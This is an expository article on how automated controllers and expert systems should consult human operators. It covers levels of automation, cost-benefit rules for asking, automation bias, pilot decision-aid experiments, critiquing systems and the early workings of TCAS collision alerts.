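# When an automated controller should consult its human operators, and in what form

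## What an interaction protocol specifies

An automated controller is a machine or program that runs a system, such as an aircraft in cruise or a chemical plant, usually under a person's supervision. An interaction protocol is the set of rules that specifies when the controller contacts that person, what form the message takes, who makes the decision, and what happens when nobody answers. Engineers and psychologists have studied such rules since at least the 1970s, mostly in human factors, the study of the fit between people and the equipment they use. The rules matter most when the controller is about to do something wrong, because they affect how likely the person is to correct the mistake.

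*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) was written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who review power plant designs. It gives the example of a program that runs a pump to keep the water in a tank at a set level. If the tank leaks, the program pumps in more water and the level holds, so the people in the control room may not know there is a problem until the pump can no longer keep up.

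The program in this example is the controller. The person in the control room is the operator, who supervises the controller, receives its messages and can overrule it. The plant might also add an expert system, which is a program that applies encoded specialist knowledge to diagnose, advise or act. For example, it could compare the inflow with the level and flag a possible leak when the inflow is high and the level is flat, using a rule written by an experienced engineer.

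In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separated advising from acting. In his diagrams, the expert system is a decision aid that answers the operator's questions, while a separate computer carries out the operator's commands. Sheridan compared the aid to an organisation's research staff and the other computer to its command staff. The first expert systems did important but not urgent work, such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, but by 1984 there were plans to put them into nuclear plants, where time is short. If a program that finds leaks can also close a valve, it is a controller as well as an expert system. Much of the older literature uses "expert system" in this wider sense, which includes programs that act as well as advise.

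### The four parts

The trigger is the condition that makes the controller contact the operator. For the tank, it could be a low water level or an unusually high inflow. A low-level trigger would alert the staff late, because the pump masks the leak, while a high-inflow trigger would alert them while there is still time to look for the hole. O'Hara and colleagues recommend that automation contact operators when it meets an obstacle to its goal or needs information that only they have. They also recommend grading messages by importance to avoid interrupting operators too much. Any trigger can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of failure usually increases the other.

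The protocol also specifies the message format. The controller can send a status report ("inflow is 40 per cent above normal"), a command ("close valve 3"), a yes-or-no request ("close valve 3?"), a multiple-choice question, or a whole plan for the operator to read through. A status report leaves the diagnosis to the operator. In a yes-or-no request the controller has already made the diagnosis, and an operator who doubts it has to think of alternatives unaided. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, objected to bare commands in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that if the operator merely passes an instruction on to a valve, the computer could just as well work a more reliable device. Advice can also include the underlying cause, the relative importance of several faults, the actions available and how to carry them out. However, people following advice react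 more slowly than people who can produce the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in working it out.

The style of automation is the standing division of authority between controller and operator. Under advice, the controller recommends and the operator acts. Under consent, or management by consent, the controller acts only after the operator approves. Under veto, or management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects in time. Some controllers act without consulting anyone.

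The remaining part is the default on silence, which is what the controller does if the operator does not answer within the time limit. Requiring consent implies that the controller does nothing, while allowing a veto implies that it goes ahead. A designer can choose other defaults, such as repeating the message, calling a colleague or moving the process to a safe state. The designer also has to choose the time limit, a problem that builders of office assistants faced early.

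Doing nothing is not always a safe default. Bainbridge wrote that an automatic system should shut down when doing so is simple and cheap, but that an aircraft in the air has to be kept stable. A person can take over if the process can run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A pressurised-water reactor can fail within seconds, and there Bainbridge saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, nobody should build the plant. O'Hara and colleagues hold that staff should be in charge of the automation and able to redirect or stop it, except for actions that people cannot reliably perform in time, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

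### Scales of automation

Most writing on the subject focuses on styles of automation and arranges them on a scale. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and has ten levels between full human control and full computer control. According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Sheridan and Verplank built the list by assigning each of a handful of functions (getting, selecting, approving and starting an action, and telling the other party about it) to the human or the computer. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that the list was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that Sheridan and Verplank never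 intended it as guidance for designers. Many people have since used it that way. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces the wording now in general circulation, which comes from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

Mica Endsley's 1987 paper, *The Application of Human Factors to the Development of Expert Systems*, treated the division of roles between pilot and expert system as a design problem separate from the choice of which systems to automate. Gawron summarises the roles as Endsley and Kiris used them in a 1995 experiment. In decision support, the system suggests and the human decides and acts. In the consensual role, the system decides and acts once the human concurs. In the monitored role, the system decides and acts, and the human can only veto. In full automation, the system decides and acts without human involvement.

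O'Hara and colleagues adapted a scale by Charles Billings so that a plant reviewer could apply it to anything from an alarm system to a computerised procedure. Their version has five levels: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. The table compares the three scales.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest role in Endsley and Kiris | Nearest level in O'Hara and colleagues |
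|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None | Manual operation |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Decision support | Shared operation, loosely |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Decision support | Shared operation, loosely |
| 4 | Suggests one | Decision support | Shared operation, loosely |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Consensual | Operation by consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Monitored | No exact match |
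| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Full automation | Autonomous operation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Full automation | Autonomous operation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides | Full automation | Autonomous operation |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | Full automation | Autonomous operation, except that staff still monitor |

Operation by exception has no row of its own because it does not fit the ten levels. In the nuclear guidance, it means that automation performs all tasks until certain specified situations arise, in which operators must approve critical decisions. Elsewhere, "management by exception" means that operators can veto an action, which goes ahead if they say nothing. A reader who assumes the two terms mean the same thing will be wrong about whether silence permits or blocks a critical decision.

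The ten levels also combine several different measures. Between levels 2 and 4, the format of the message changes from a long menu to a single proposal. Between 5 and 6, the meaning of silence changes. From 7 to 9, the computer's authority stays the same, and only the condition for reporting afterwards changes. The scale thus varies three of the four parts of a protocol, each over a different range of levels, so a designer can learn about only one of them at a time from a level number.

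Two systems can both be at the level of consent, acting only on approval, and still differ in when they contact the operator and what the message covers. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerised plant procedure that runs through a predefined sequence of steps and then stops for the operator. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes a tool for sorting documents into topics, which proposes merging or splitting a set of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks the accept button. The plant procedure stops at a fixed point, which the operator can see coming, and its message concerns the next stretch of the written procedure. The document tool contacts the user when it has a change to propose, and its message concerns one merge or split. An operator could be good at catching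 errors in one of these systems and poor at it in the other, and the level they share would not predict the difference.

Researchers have tried to fix the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves divided automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), and a system can be at a high level in one stage and a low level in another. Kaber and Endsley likewise assigned monitoring, generating options, selecting and implementing separately. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the ten levels "mind-limiting", because a single line implies that every gain in automation is a loss of human control. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes and asks designers to aim high on both. The 2025 review of visual analytics still used the old scale, though the systems it covered occupied only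 five of the ten levels.

### When asking pays

A style specifies who has authority, but not whether a particular question is worth the operator's time. The usual method for deciding that comes from decision theory, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that read incoming e-mail and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. Horvitz's team trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability that the user wanted the service. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

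The program chooses among acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing their expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let g be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, acting is worth 1 if the user has the goal and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6 in the same two cases, and doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1. Asking has intermediate values because a needless question does less harm than a needless action, but a wanted action is better without a question first. The expected utilities are then g for acting, 0.6 + 0.2g for asking and 1 − 0.8g for doing nothing. The program should therefore do nothing when g is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

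The thresholds depend on the circumstances. The program should be surer before acting when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action does more harm then. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help is worse, so the threshold for acting falls. Horvitz also found that people prefer to spend more time on long messages before they accept an offer of help, and LookOut timed its offers to allow for this. If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want the service.

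The uncertainty in LookOut was about what the user wanted, and the user is the authority on that. In a plant, the uncertainty is about whether the controller's intended action is correct, and the operator may also be wrong about that. Horvitz's method still applies, but the calculation needs two more probabilities, so the inequality derived here extends the method and does not appear in Horvitz's paper.

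Let p be the chance that the controller's intended action is right, and L the loss if a wrong action goes through. If the controller acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it first pays the interruption cost c: the attention, time and delay that one contact with the operator uses up. When the action is wrong, the operator corrects it with probability q, so a loss of (1 − p)(1 − q)L remains. When the action is right, the operator spoils it with probability r, by blocking it or replacing it with a worse one. If a spoiled action costs as much as a wrong one, that adds prL. Asking is better when

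c + (1 − p)(1 − q)L + prL < (1 − p)L,

which simplifies to

(1 − p)qL > c + prL.

The left side is the loss that the operator can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss caused by asking, through interruption and good actions undone.

Suppose the controller is right 95 per cent of the time, a wrong action causes a loss of 1,000, each interruption causes a loss of 10, and the operator spoils 2 per cent of right actions. The right-hand side is then 10 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 29. An operator who corrects 80 per cent of errors prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40, so the controller should ask. An operator who corrects 14 per cent prevents an expected loss of only 7, so the controller should not ask, because asking would raise the total expected loss from 50 to 72. The break-even point is q = 0.58.

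Higher stakes do not always justify asking. As L grows, the interruption cost becomes negligible and the condition becomes (1 − p)q > pr. At p = 0.95 and r = 0.02, q must be above 0.38. At p = 0.99 and the same r, not even an operator who catches every error meets the condition, because right actions are so common that spoiling 2 per cent of them does more damage than all the errors together. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a spoiled right action costs as much as a wrong one. Often it only causes a delay. If a wrong action costs 10,000 and an unnecessary refusal 100, a controller that is right 99 per cent of the time should ask an operator with q = 0.8, because the expected saving of 80 far exceeds the expected cost of 12. Irreversible actions tend to have this asymmetry, and they are the best candidates for a question.

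The rule is also weak because it depends on the controller's own estimate of p. An overconfident controller will skip the question in the very cases where it is wrong.

### The chance of a correction

For comparing protocols it helps to have one figure for the whole route from a wrong action to its repair. Correction probability is the chance that the operator puts right a wrong action by the controller, under a given protocol. The name and the breakdown are a bookkeeping device and not a standard measure in human factors. Given that the controller is about to do something wrong, four things have to happen in order: the controller asks the operator, the operator notices the error, the operator answers in time, and the controller obeys. The correction probability is the product of their chances, each conditional on the steps before it:

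P(asks) × P(notices, if asked) × P(answers in time, if noticed) × P(obeys, if answered in time).

The q in the rule for asking is the product of the last three factors, since the rule assumes that the controller has asked. If an operator notices one error in five and answers in time in 70 per cent of those cases, q is 0.14 even if the controller always obeys. The correction probability is well below the individual chances even when they are all high. If each of the four chances is 0.9, the correction probability is 0.66, and about a third of the wrong actions go through.

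Each part of the protocol mainly affects one factor. The trigger determines whether the controller consults the operator. In the leaking tank, an alarm set on the water level keeps the first factor near zero as long as the pump can compensate for the leak, and operator skill cannot make up for this. The message format affects whether the operator notices the request, and the time limit affects whether the answer counts. The style of automation determines whether the controller must follow the answer, although at level 10 of the old scale it does not have to.

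The product leaves out two ways an error can be stopped. An operator may notice the trouble without any message, for example by seeing a puddle while walking past the tank. And if a controller needs consent, an operator's silence blocks a wrong action even when no one has noticed the error. Silence blocks right actions too, so it cannot count as a correction. Under a veto protocol, silence lets both right and wrong actions proceed. The size of the difference between the two protocols has to be measured by experiment, as with the crews of Patriot missile batteries.

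### What automation does to the operator

Bainbridge argues that automation reduces the operator's abilities, which we have so far treated as fixed numbers. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Automating most of the work makes the operator worse at these remaining tasks, for several separate reasons.

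Manual skill fades without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting with few, smooth actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. A person at the controls also keeps the plant's current state in mind, while someone who only monitors does not. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. A takeover also usually comes when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running.

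Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Vigilance studies since Mackworth in 1950 have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the pump does in the leaking tank, until the fault is beyond control.

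If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". In the rule for asking, a better controller lowers p, because it makes fewer errors, and also lowers q, because operators who rarely have to catch errors become worse at it. Both changes reduce the left-hand side. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need help, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

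*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from scattered studies of process control and aviation, and later experiments support some parts of it better than others. Endsley and Kiris had people perform a navigation task with an expert system that then failed. Gawron reports that those who had been working manually gave the highest share of correct responses, and those under full automation the lowest. The evidence on skill is more mixed. In 2006, Young, Fanjoy and Suckow published ratings of 110 professional pilots in simulated flight that linked the use of automation to weaker manual flying. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that instrument scanning and hand flying had held up, but thinking skills, such as navigating without the flight computer, had not. That loss matters particularly for supervision, because catching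 a controller's error is mostly thinking. O'Hara and colleagues caution that many of the studies they reviewed used students doing simple tasks on desktop displays, and that nobody knows how well the results apply to trained professionals in a control room.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies: operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, and automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading little by little. Kaber and Endsley tested different ways of dividing the work between person and computer. They had 30 students clear moving targets from a screen at ten levels of automation, with sudden returns to manual control. The students cleared the most targets when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer only helped to carry it out. They were slower when they shared the choice of strategy with the computer. Remedies can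 also backfire. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take Bainbridge's "irony" to mean a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce, and they make the same criticism of training, procedures and design, the usual tools of human factors engineering.

Even an operator who can check the controller properly, unlike Bainbridge's, may fail to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Kaber and Endsley describe a related problem, complacency, as over-trust in a computer controller. They say it usually arises with highly reliable automation, which gives people good grounds for confidence. They cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off and did not check them by hand, and the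 automatic warning they relied on failed to sound.

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) distinguishes two choices that involve trust, whether to comply when automation proposes a decision and whether to rely on automation that is already acting. In both cases, the danger is trust that does not match the machine's reliability. Too much trust makes the operator less likely to notice an error, which lowers q, while too little leads the operator to override correct actions, which raises r. Workload can shift the same person from too much trust to too little. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that people were willing to let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

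## Advice to pilots: how the form and timing of a recommendation change the decision

When an expert system only advises, the operator makes every decision. Two of the four factors in the correction probability are then close to 1, because every recommendation reaches the operator and only the operator can act on it. Whether a bad recommendation is carried out depends on whether the operator notices the problem in time. Experiments with technicians, pilots and laboratory staff suggest that the form and timing of the advice affect whether operators notice, even though their formal authority stays the same.

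Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in a piece of equipment. The system told the technician what to check, and the technician made each check and entered the result until the system named a fault. This arrangement works while a case follows the path the designers expected, but it breaks down when a technician enters a wrong value, the equipment behaves in a way the rules do not cover, or the program has a bug. In such cases, technicians who formed their own ideas about the fault and judged whether the next request made sense did better than those who passively followed the system. Some of that difference may be due to skill, since a technician who understands the device is better able both to depart from the system's path and to find the fault.

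Two years earlier, Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), had criticised the thinking behind such systems. Designers concentrated on building a machine that was usually right, and left the user to collect its data and filter out any poor solutions. Woods doubted that the user could do the filtering. The user is responsible for the outcome and may override the machine in principle, but can only accept or reject what it offers. Some users will find reasons to reject everything, while others will never override because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods quotes a description of circuit designers whose layout program does the whole job except for five wires. The engineer is supposed to finish the wiring, but does not know why the program put everything else where it did, and so has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

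Woods also suggested measuring filtering with signal detection theory, which separates two influences on a person's yes-or-no judgements. Sensitivity is how well the person tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting one. In the rule for asking, q was the chance that the operator corrects a wrong action and r the chance that the operator spoils a right one. Greater sensitivity can raise q and lower r. A stricter criterion for accepting advice raises both, because the operator rejects more good advice along with the bad.

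### Three ways to plan a route

Airline crews often change their route in flight, usually because of weather. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a planning program built around a weather map. Three versions were tested, each on ten airline pilots. The 30 pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines.

In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. The constraints version added a route finder: the pilot set the worst turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools, and the computer also displayed a recommended route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.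 It chose that route on the assumption that the pilot wanted no turbulence or precipitation.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated weather forecasts as certain. Storms in that area are volatile, and these two could have grown together with the aircraft between them, so a western route was safer. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who made each choice.

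| Case | Choice | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | The northern side, which was faster | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | The northern side, which the computer favoured | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is right, but it compares four pilots with one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The correction rate is also uncertain. Of the ten pilots who saw the bad recommendation immediately, six rejected it, but with so few pilots the true rate could be anywhere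 from about 30 to 80 per cent.

The comparison also doesn't isolate timing, because the sketching version never recommended a route. The constraints and automatic versions come closer, since both could produce the eastern route and differed in whether the pilot had to ask for it. The split between those two versions was three against four. But a pilot who asked could also get a better recommendation, because the program proposed a western route if he allowed light turbulence and light precipitation.

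Case 1 gives firmer evidence that the design changed the decision. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nearly everyone with a route finder took the computer's route, which turned south again close to the storm. Six of the ten who sketched chose a more cautious path further north. A difference this large between the three groups would arise by chance less than once in 200 experiments.

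Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud, so they could trace the cause. Pilots who sketched had to choose the route leg by leg. At one navigation point, they had to decide whether to continue east or turn towards the destination, so they zoomed in on the map. The close-up showed that turning would take them near the forecast storm, and pilots who saw this began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a route finder looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it. They had the same data and authority as the pilots who sketched, but nothing in their task led them to zoom in.

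All the routes in Case 1 were reasonable, so the extra caution made no difference to safety there. It could have made a difference in Case 3, but the pilots who accepted the computer's bad route had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew a western route, found moderate turbulence on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. With no other alternative in mind, they returned to the route already on the screen, which they had not checked for faults as they had their own. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

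A warning against over-trust would do little for pilots who had already looked for alternatives. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare two candidates on the same terms. They added that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to see that all the suggestions were poor.

Keeping the pilot busy also had drawbacks. In Case 2, four of the ten pilots who sketched routes went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group did not know that the southern route had strong headwinds because they had not looked at the wind display. In Case 3, one sketcher flew around the entire storm to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the dangerous eastern route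 without any suggestion from the computer, because he decided on each leg separately and never compared the two sides. Case 4 showed no clear effect of design. There were fewer possible routes, and the pilots disagreed about whether staying farther from the storm was worth a little more fuel, a question with no single right answer.

### Reporting a condition or ordering an action

The flight-planning pilots had time to draw and compare routes. A pilot dealing with ice on the aircraft has much less time, and the right response depends on where the ice is. The pilot should lower the nose if the wing stalls but pull back if the tailplane stalls, and pulling back would make a wing stall worse. An expert system can help by identifying the condition, but if it identifies the wrong one, the pilot may do the opposite of what is needed.

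In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two forms of decision aid on 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had a status display, which described the icing condition, nine had a command display, which showed what to do about it, and nine had no aid. The experimenters also varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the type of icing was, when the ice appeared, and whether the autopilot was on.

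Pilots using a status or command display handled the icing better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Pilots can check a status report against the aircraft's behaviour before they act. A command leaves out the diagnosis, so a pilot who doubts it has to work out the reasoning behind it while flying.

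Whether perfect reliability is really the dividing line depends on how much the two displays help when they are right. Let a be the share of occasions on which the aid is accurate. Suppose that a correct command is worth G more than a correct status report, and that a wrong command costs D more than a wrong status report. Commands are then better on average when

aG > (1 − a)D.

If G is zero, status reports are better at any reliability short of 100 per cent, as Sarter and Schroeder concluded. If correct commands have an advantage, commands become the better choice above some lower reliability, which is 80 per cent when D is four times as large as G. The advantage of a command is speed. This advantage grows as time runs out, which is why collision avoidance systems give spoken commands to pilots who have only seconds to respond.

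The evidence is strongest for the gap between accurate and inaccurate advice, because each pilot with a display received both. The finding that bad advice was worse than no aid and the contrast between status and command displays both come from comparing different groups of pilots, with only nine in each group.

### Critiquing

A designer can also reverse the order and have the human propose first. Critiquing systems, or critics, are programs that take a description of the problem and the user's solution, then comment on that solution. According to DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, critics suit open-ended work where nobody can encode all the relevant knowledge, and they suit users who are unwilling to give up the decision. A critic only needs to recognise some of the mistakes people make, and does not have to be able to solve the whole problem.

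*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of a critic in blood banking. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff may need to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, because some would attack the donor's red cells. They test the blood against cells with known markers and rule out candidates, and an error at this step can lead them to the wrong antibody. One group of medical technologists solved four cases with the critic, and another solved them without decision support. The group with the critic had a much lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005).

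This is far stronger statistical evidence than the flight-planning study offers on its bad recommendation, but it shows only that criticism is better than no support, because the technologists in the control group had no help. To show that criticism is better than advice given at the start, an experimenter would have to compare the two forms using the same knowledge in both.

A critic will nevertheless probably do less damage when its knowledge fails. In Case 3 of the flight-planning study, the automatic version gave a bad plan to pilots who might not have thought of it. A critic that also treated the forecast as certain would have supplied no plan, and nine of the ten pilots who sketched found a different route by themselves. It would not have helped the tenth, because it would not have flagged a route between two storms. A faulty critic can also flag a correct solution as wrong, and a user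 who gives way to it is worse off than with no critic.

A critic that waits for a finished solution may comment too late. The user may have spent a long time on a plan that needs replacing, and in an emergency there may be no time to start again. Two of the pilots who sketched in Case 3 made six attempts before they settled on a route. DRDC Valcartier's definition also allows a critic to work on partial solutions, so it can point out a doubtful step when the user takes it, while the step is still easy to correct. More frequent comments mean more interruptions, so the designer has to decide which errors are serious enough to mention at once. Even early comments don't help when the user has only a few seconds to make the whole decision.

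The other objection is that people ignore criticism once they have made up their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 people who answered a problem, rated their confidence from one to five, and then saw an AI system's answer. In the 206 trials where the two answers differed, more confident people were less likely to switch, with an odds ratio of 0.58. If this ratio applies to each point on the scale, the odds of switching at the highest confidence are about a ninth of those at the lowest. A person who would switch 80 per cent of the time at the lowest confidence would then switch about 31 per cent of the time at the highest.

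Confidence still had an effect after the analysis controlled for whether the person's first answer and the AI's were correct, so that resistance cannot be explained only by confident people being right more often. A critic is therefore likely to have the least influence on confident mistakes, which are also the ones people are least likely to find for themselves. Critiquing can still work, because the technologists in the blood-bank study must have acted on enough of the comments to reduce their errors. But the effect of confidence suggests that a critic should give the user something to check, such as the test result that contradicts the diagnosis, since a confident person can easily dismiss a bare disagreement.

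### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

Recent experiments on AI advice often use a procedure that resembles critiquing. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, the participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's prediction, and then makes a final decision. The first prediction shows what the participant would have decided alone, so the experimenter can count how often advice corrects a mistake and how often it leads the participant to abandon a correct answer. Because everyone answers before seeing the advice, the procedure cannot by itself show what participants would have decided if the advice had come first.

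Much everyday software shows a recommendation before users have formed a view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives search summaries and workplace programs as examples. In its experiments, people with AI advice were less willing to say that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to admit ignorance, but still less willing than people without advice. It also made them more likely to override the AI, which improved their accuracy. An operator who says "I don't know" tells colleagues that the case needs another look. If the operator adopts the AI's answer instead, colleagues don't get that warning, and a supervisor who later reads the record sees only an ordinary decision.

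Several experimenters have tried to make people think harder about advice without changing when it arrives. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how people used an AI system's suggestions before and after various features were added. Showing the AI's confidence led people to follow its suggestions more when they were right and less when they were wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence changed little. Questions about the AI's reasoning prompted more critical thought, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more encouraging result by Li and colleagues, who found that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

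Over-reliance can fall without decisions improving. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the detail of an AI's advice and the accompanying explanations. The AI was right in 75 per cent of cases. The variations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. In Woods's terms, they changed the response criterion but not sensitivity.

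The arithmetic shows why this matters. When people override a share q of the wrong advice and a share r of the right advice, their accuracy on a two-way choice is

0.75(1 − r) + 0.25q.

Overriding raises accuracy above the AI's own 75 per cent only if the share of wrong advice that people override is more than three times the share of right advice that they override. Someone who overrides good and bad advice at the same rate is right 70 per cent of the time if that rate is 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of the time if it is 20 per cent. In the experiment, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so people would have been more accurate if they had accepted all the advice. A format that only made them more sceptical would have lowered their accuracy further.

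A more useful change might direct pilots' attention to the part of the map where the risk lies, as the leg-by-leg task did for the sketching pilots. Looking there gave them a reason to distrust one particular route, which a general warning about the computer would not have given them.

The human and the AI can also judge the problem separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements produces more accurate answers than people give with AI advice. Woods considered a similar arrangement in 1985, in which the user solves the problem separately and then compares answers, and asked whether two solvers doing the same job would be more reliable than two doing different jobs.

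It helps to have the person and the machine judge independently, because their disagreements reveal possible errors. Suppose that a machine is wrong in 20 per cent of cases on a two-way choice and a person working alone is wrong in 10 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and every other error produces a disagreement. Now suppose that the person sees the machine's answer first and accepts 40 per cent of its errors, the share of pilots who accepted the bad route in the automatic group. Both are then wrong in 8 per cent of cases, and nobody has any reason to check those cases again. Keeping the judgements separate requires the person to do the whole task every time and someone to settle the disagreements, which would arise in 26 per cent of cases in this example.

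## Aircraft collision avoidance: orders when there are only seconds to act

A pilot planning a route around a storm has minutes to consider a recommendation, but pilots on a collision course may have only seconds. In 2002, two airliners over southern Germany closed the last 7 nautical miles between them in 36 seconds. To prevent such collisions, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives the pilot spoken orders to climb or descend. These orders are formally still advice, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre, but the system only works if the pilot obeys at once.

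*Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the version used on airliners. Work on collision avoidance began in earnest after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The system is a last resort for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart, and it needs no equipment on the ground. The United States made it compulsory on larger airliners by the end of 1993, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, required it worldwide from 2003.

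### From warning to order

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and their replies reveal how far away and how high they are. The computer then estimates the time left until the closest approach, which engineers call tau:

tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots.

It also estimates the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, and it issues an alert when both times fall below a threshold. Aircraft can drift together so slowly that tau stays high, so the system also applies fixed limits on distance and height.

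The earlier alert, the traffic advisory, comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach when the aircraft is between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, and about 20 seconds before it near the ground. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. The pilots should look for it and prepare to act, but not manoeuvre yet. The resolution advisory, which orders a manoeuvre, follows at 35 seconds at those cruising altitudes and at 15 seconds near the ground. The system gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. FAA slides for a 2024 ICAO meeting give the same ranges.

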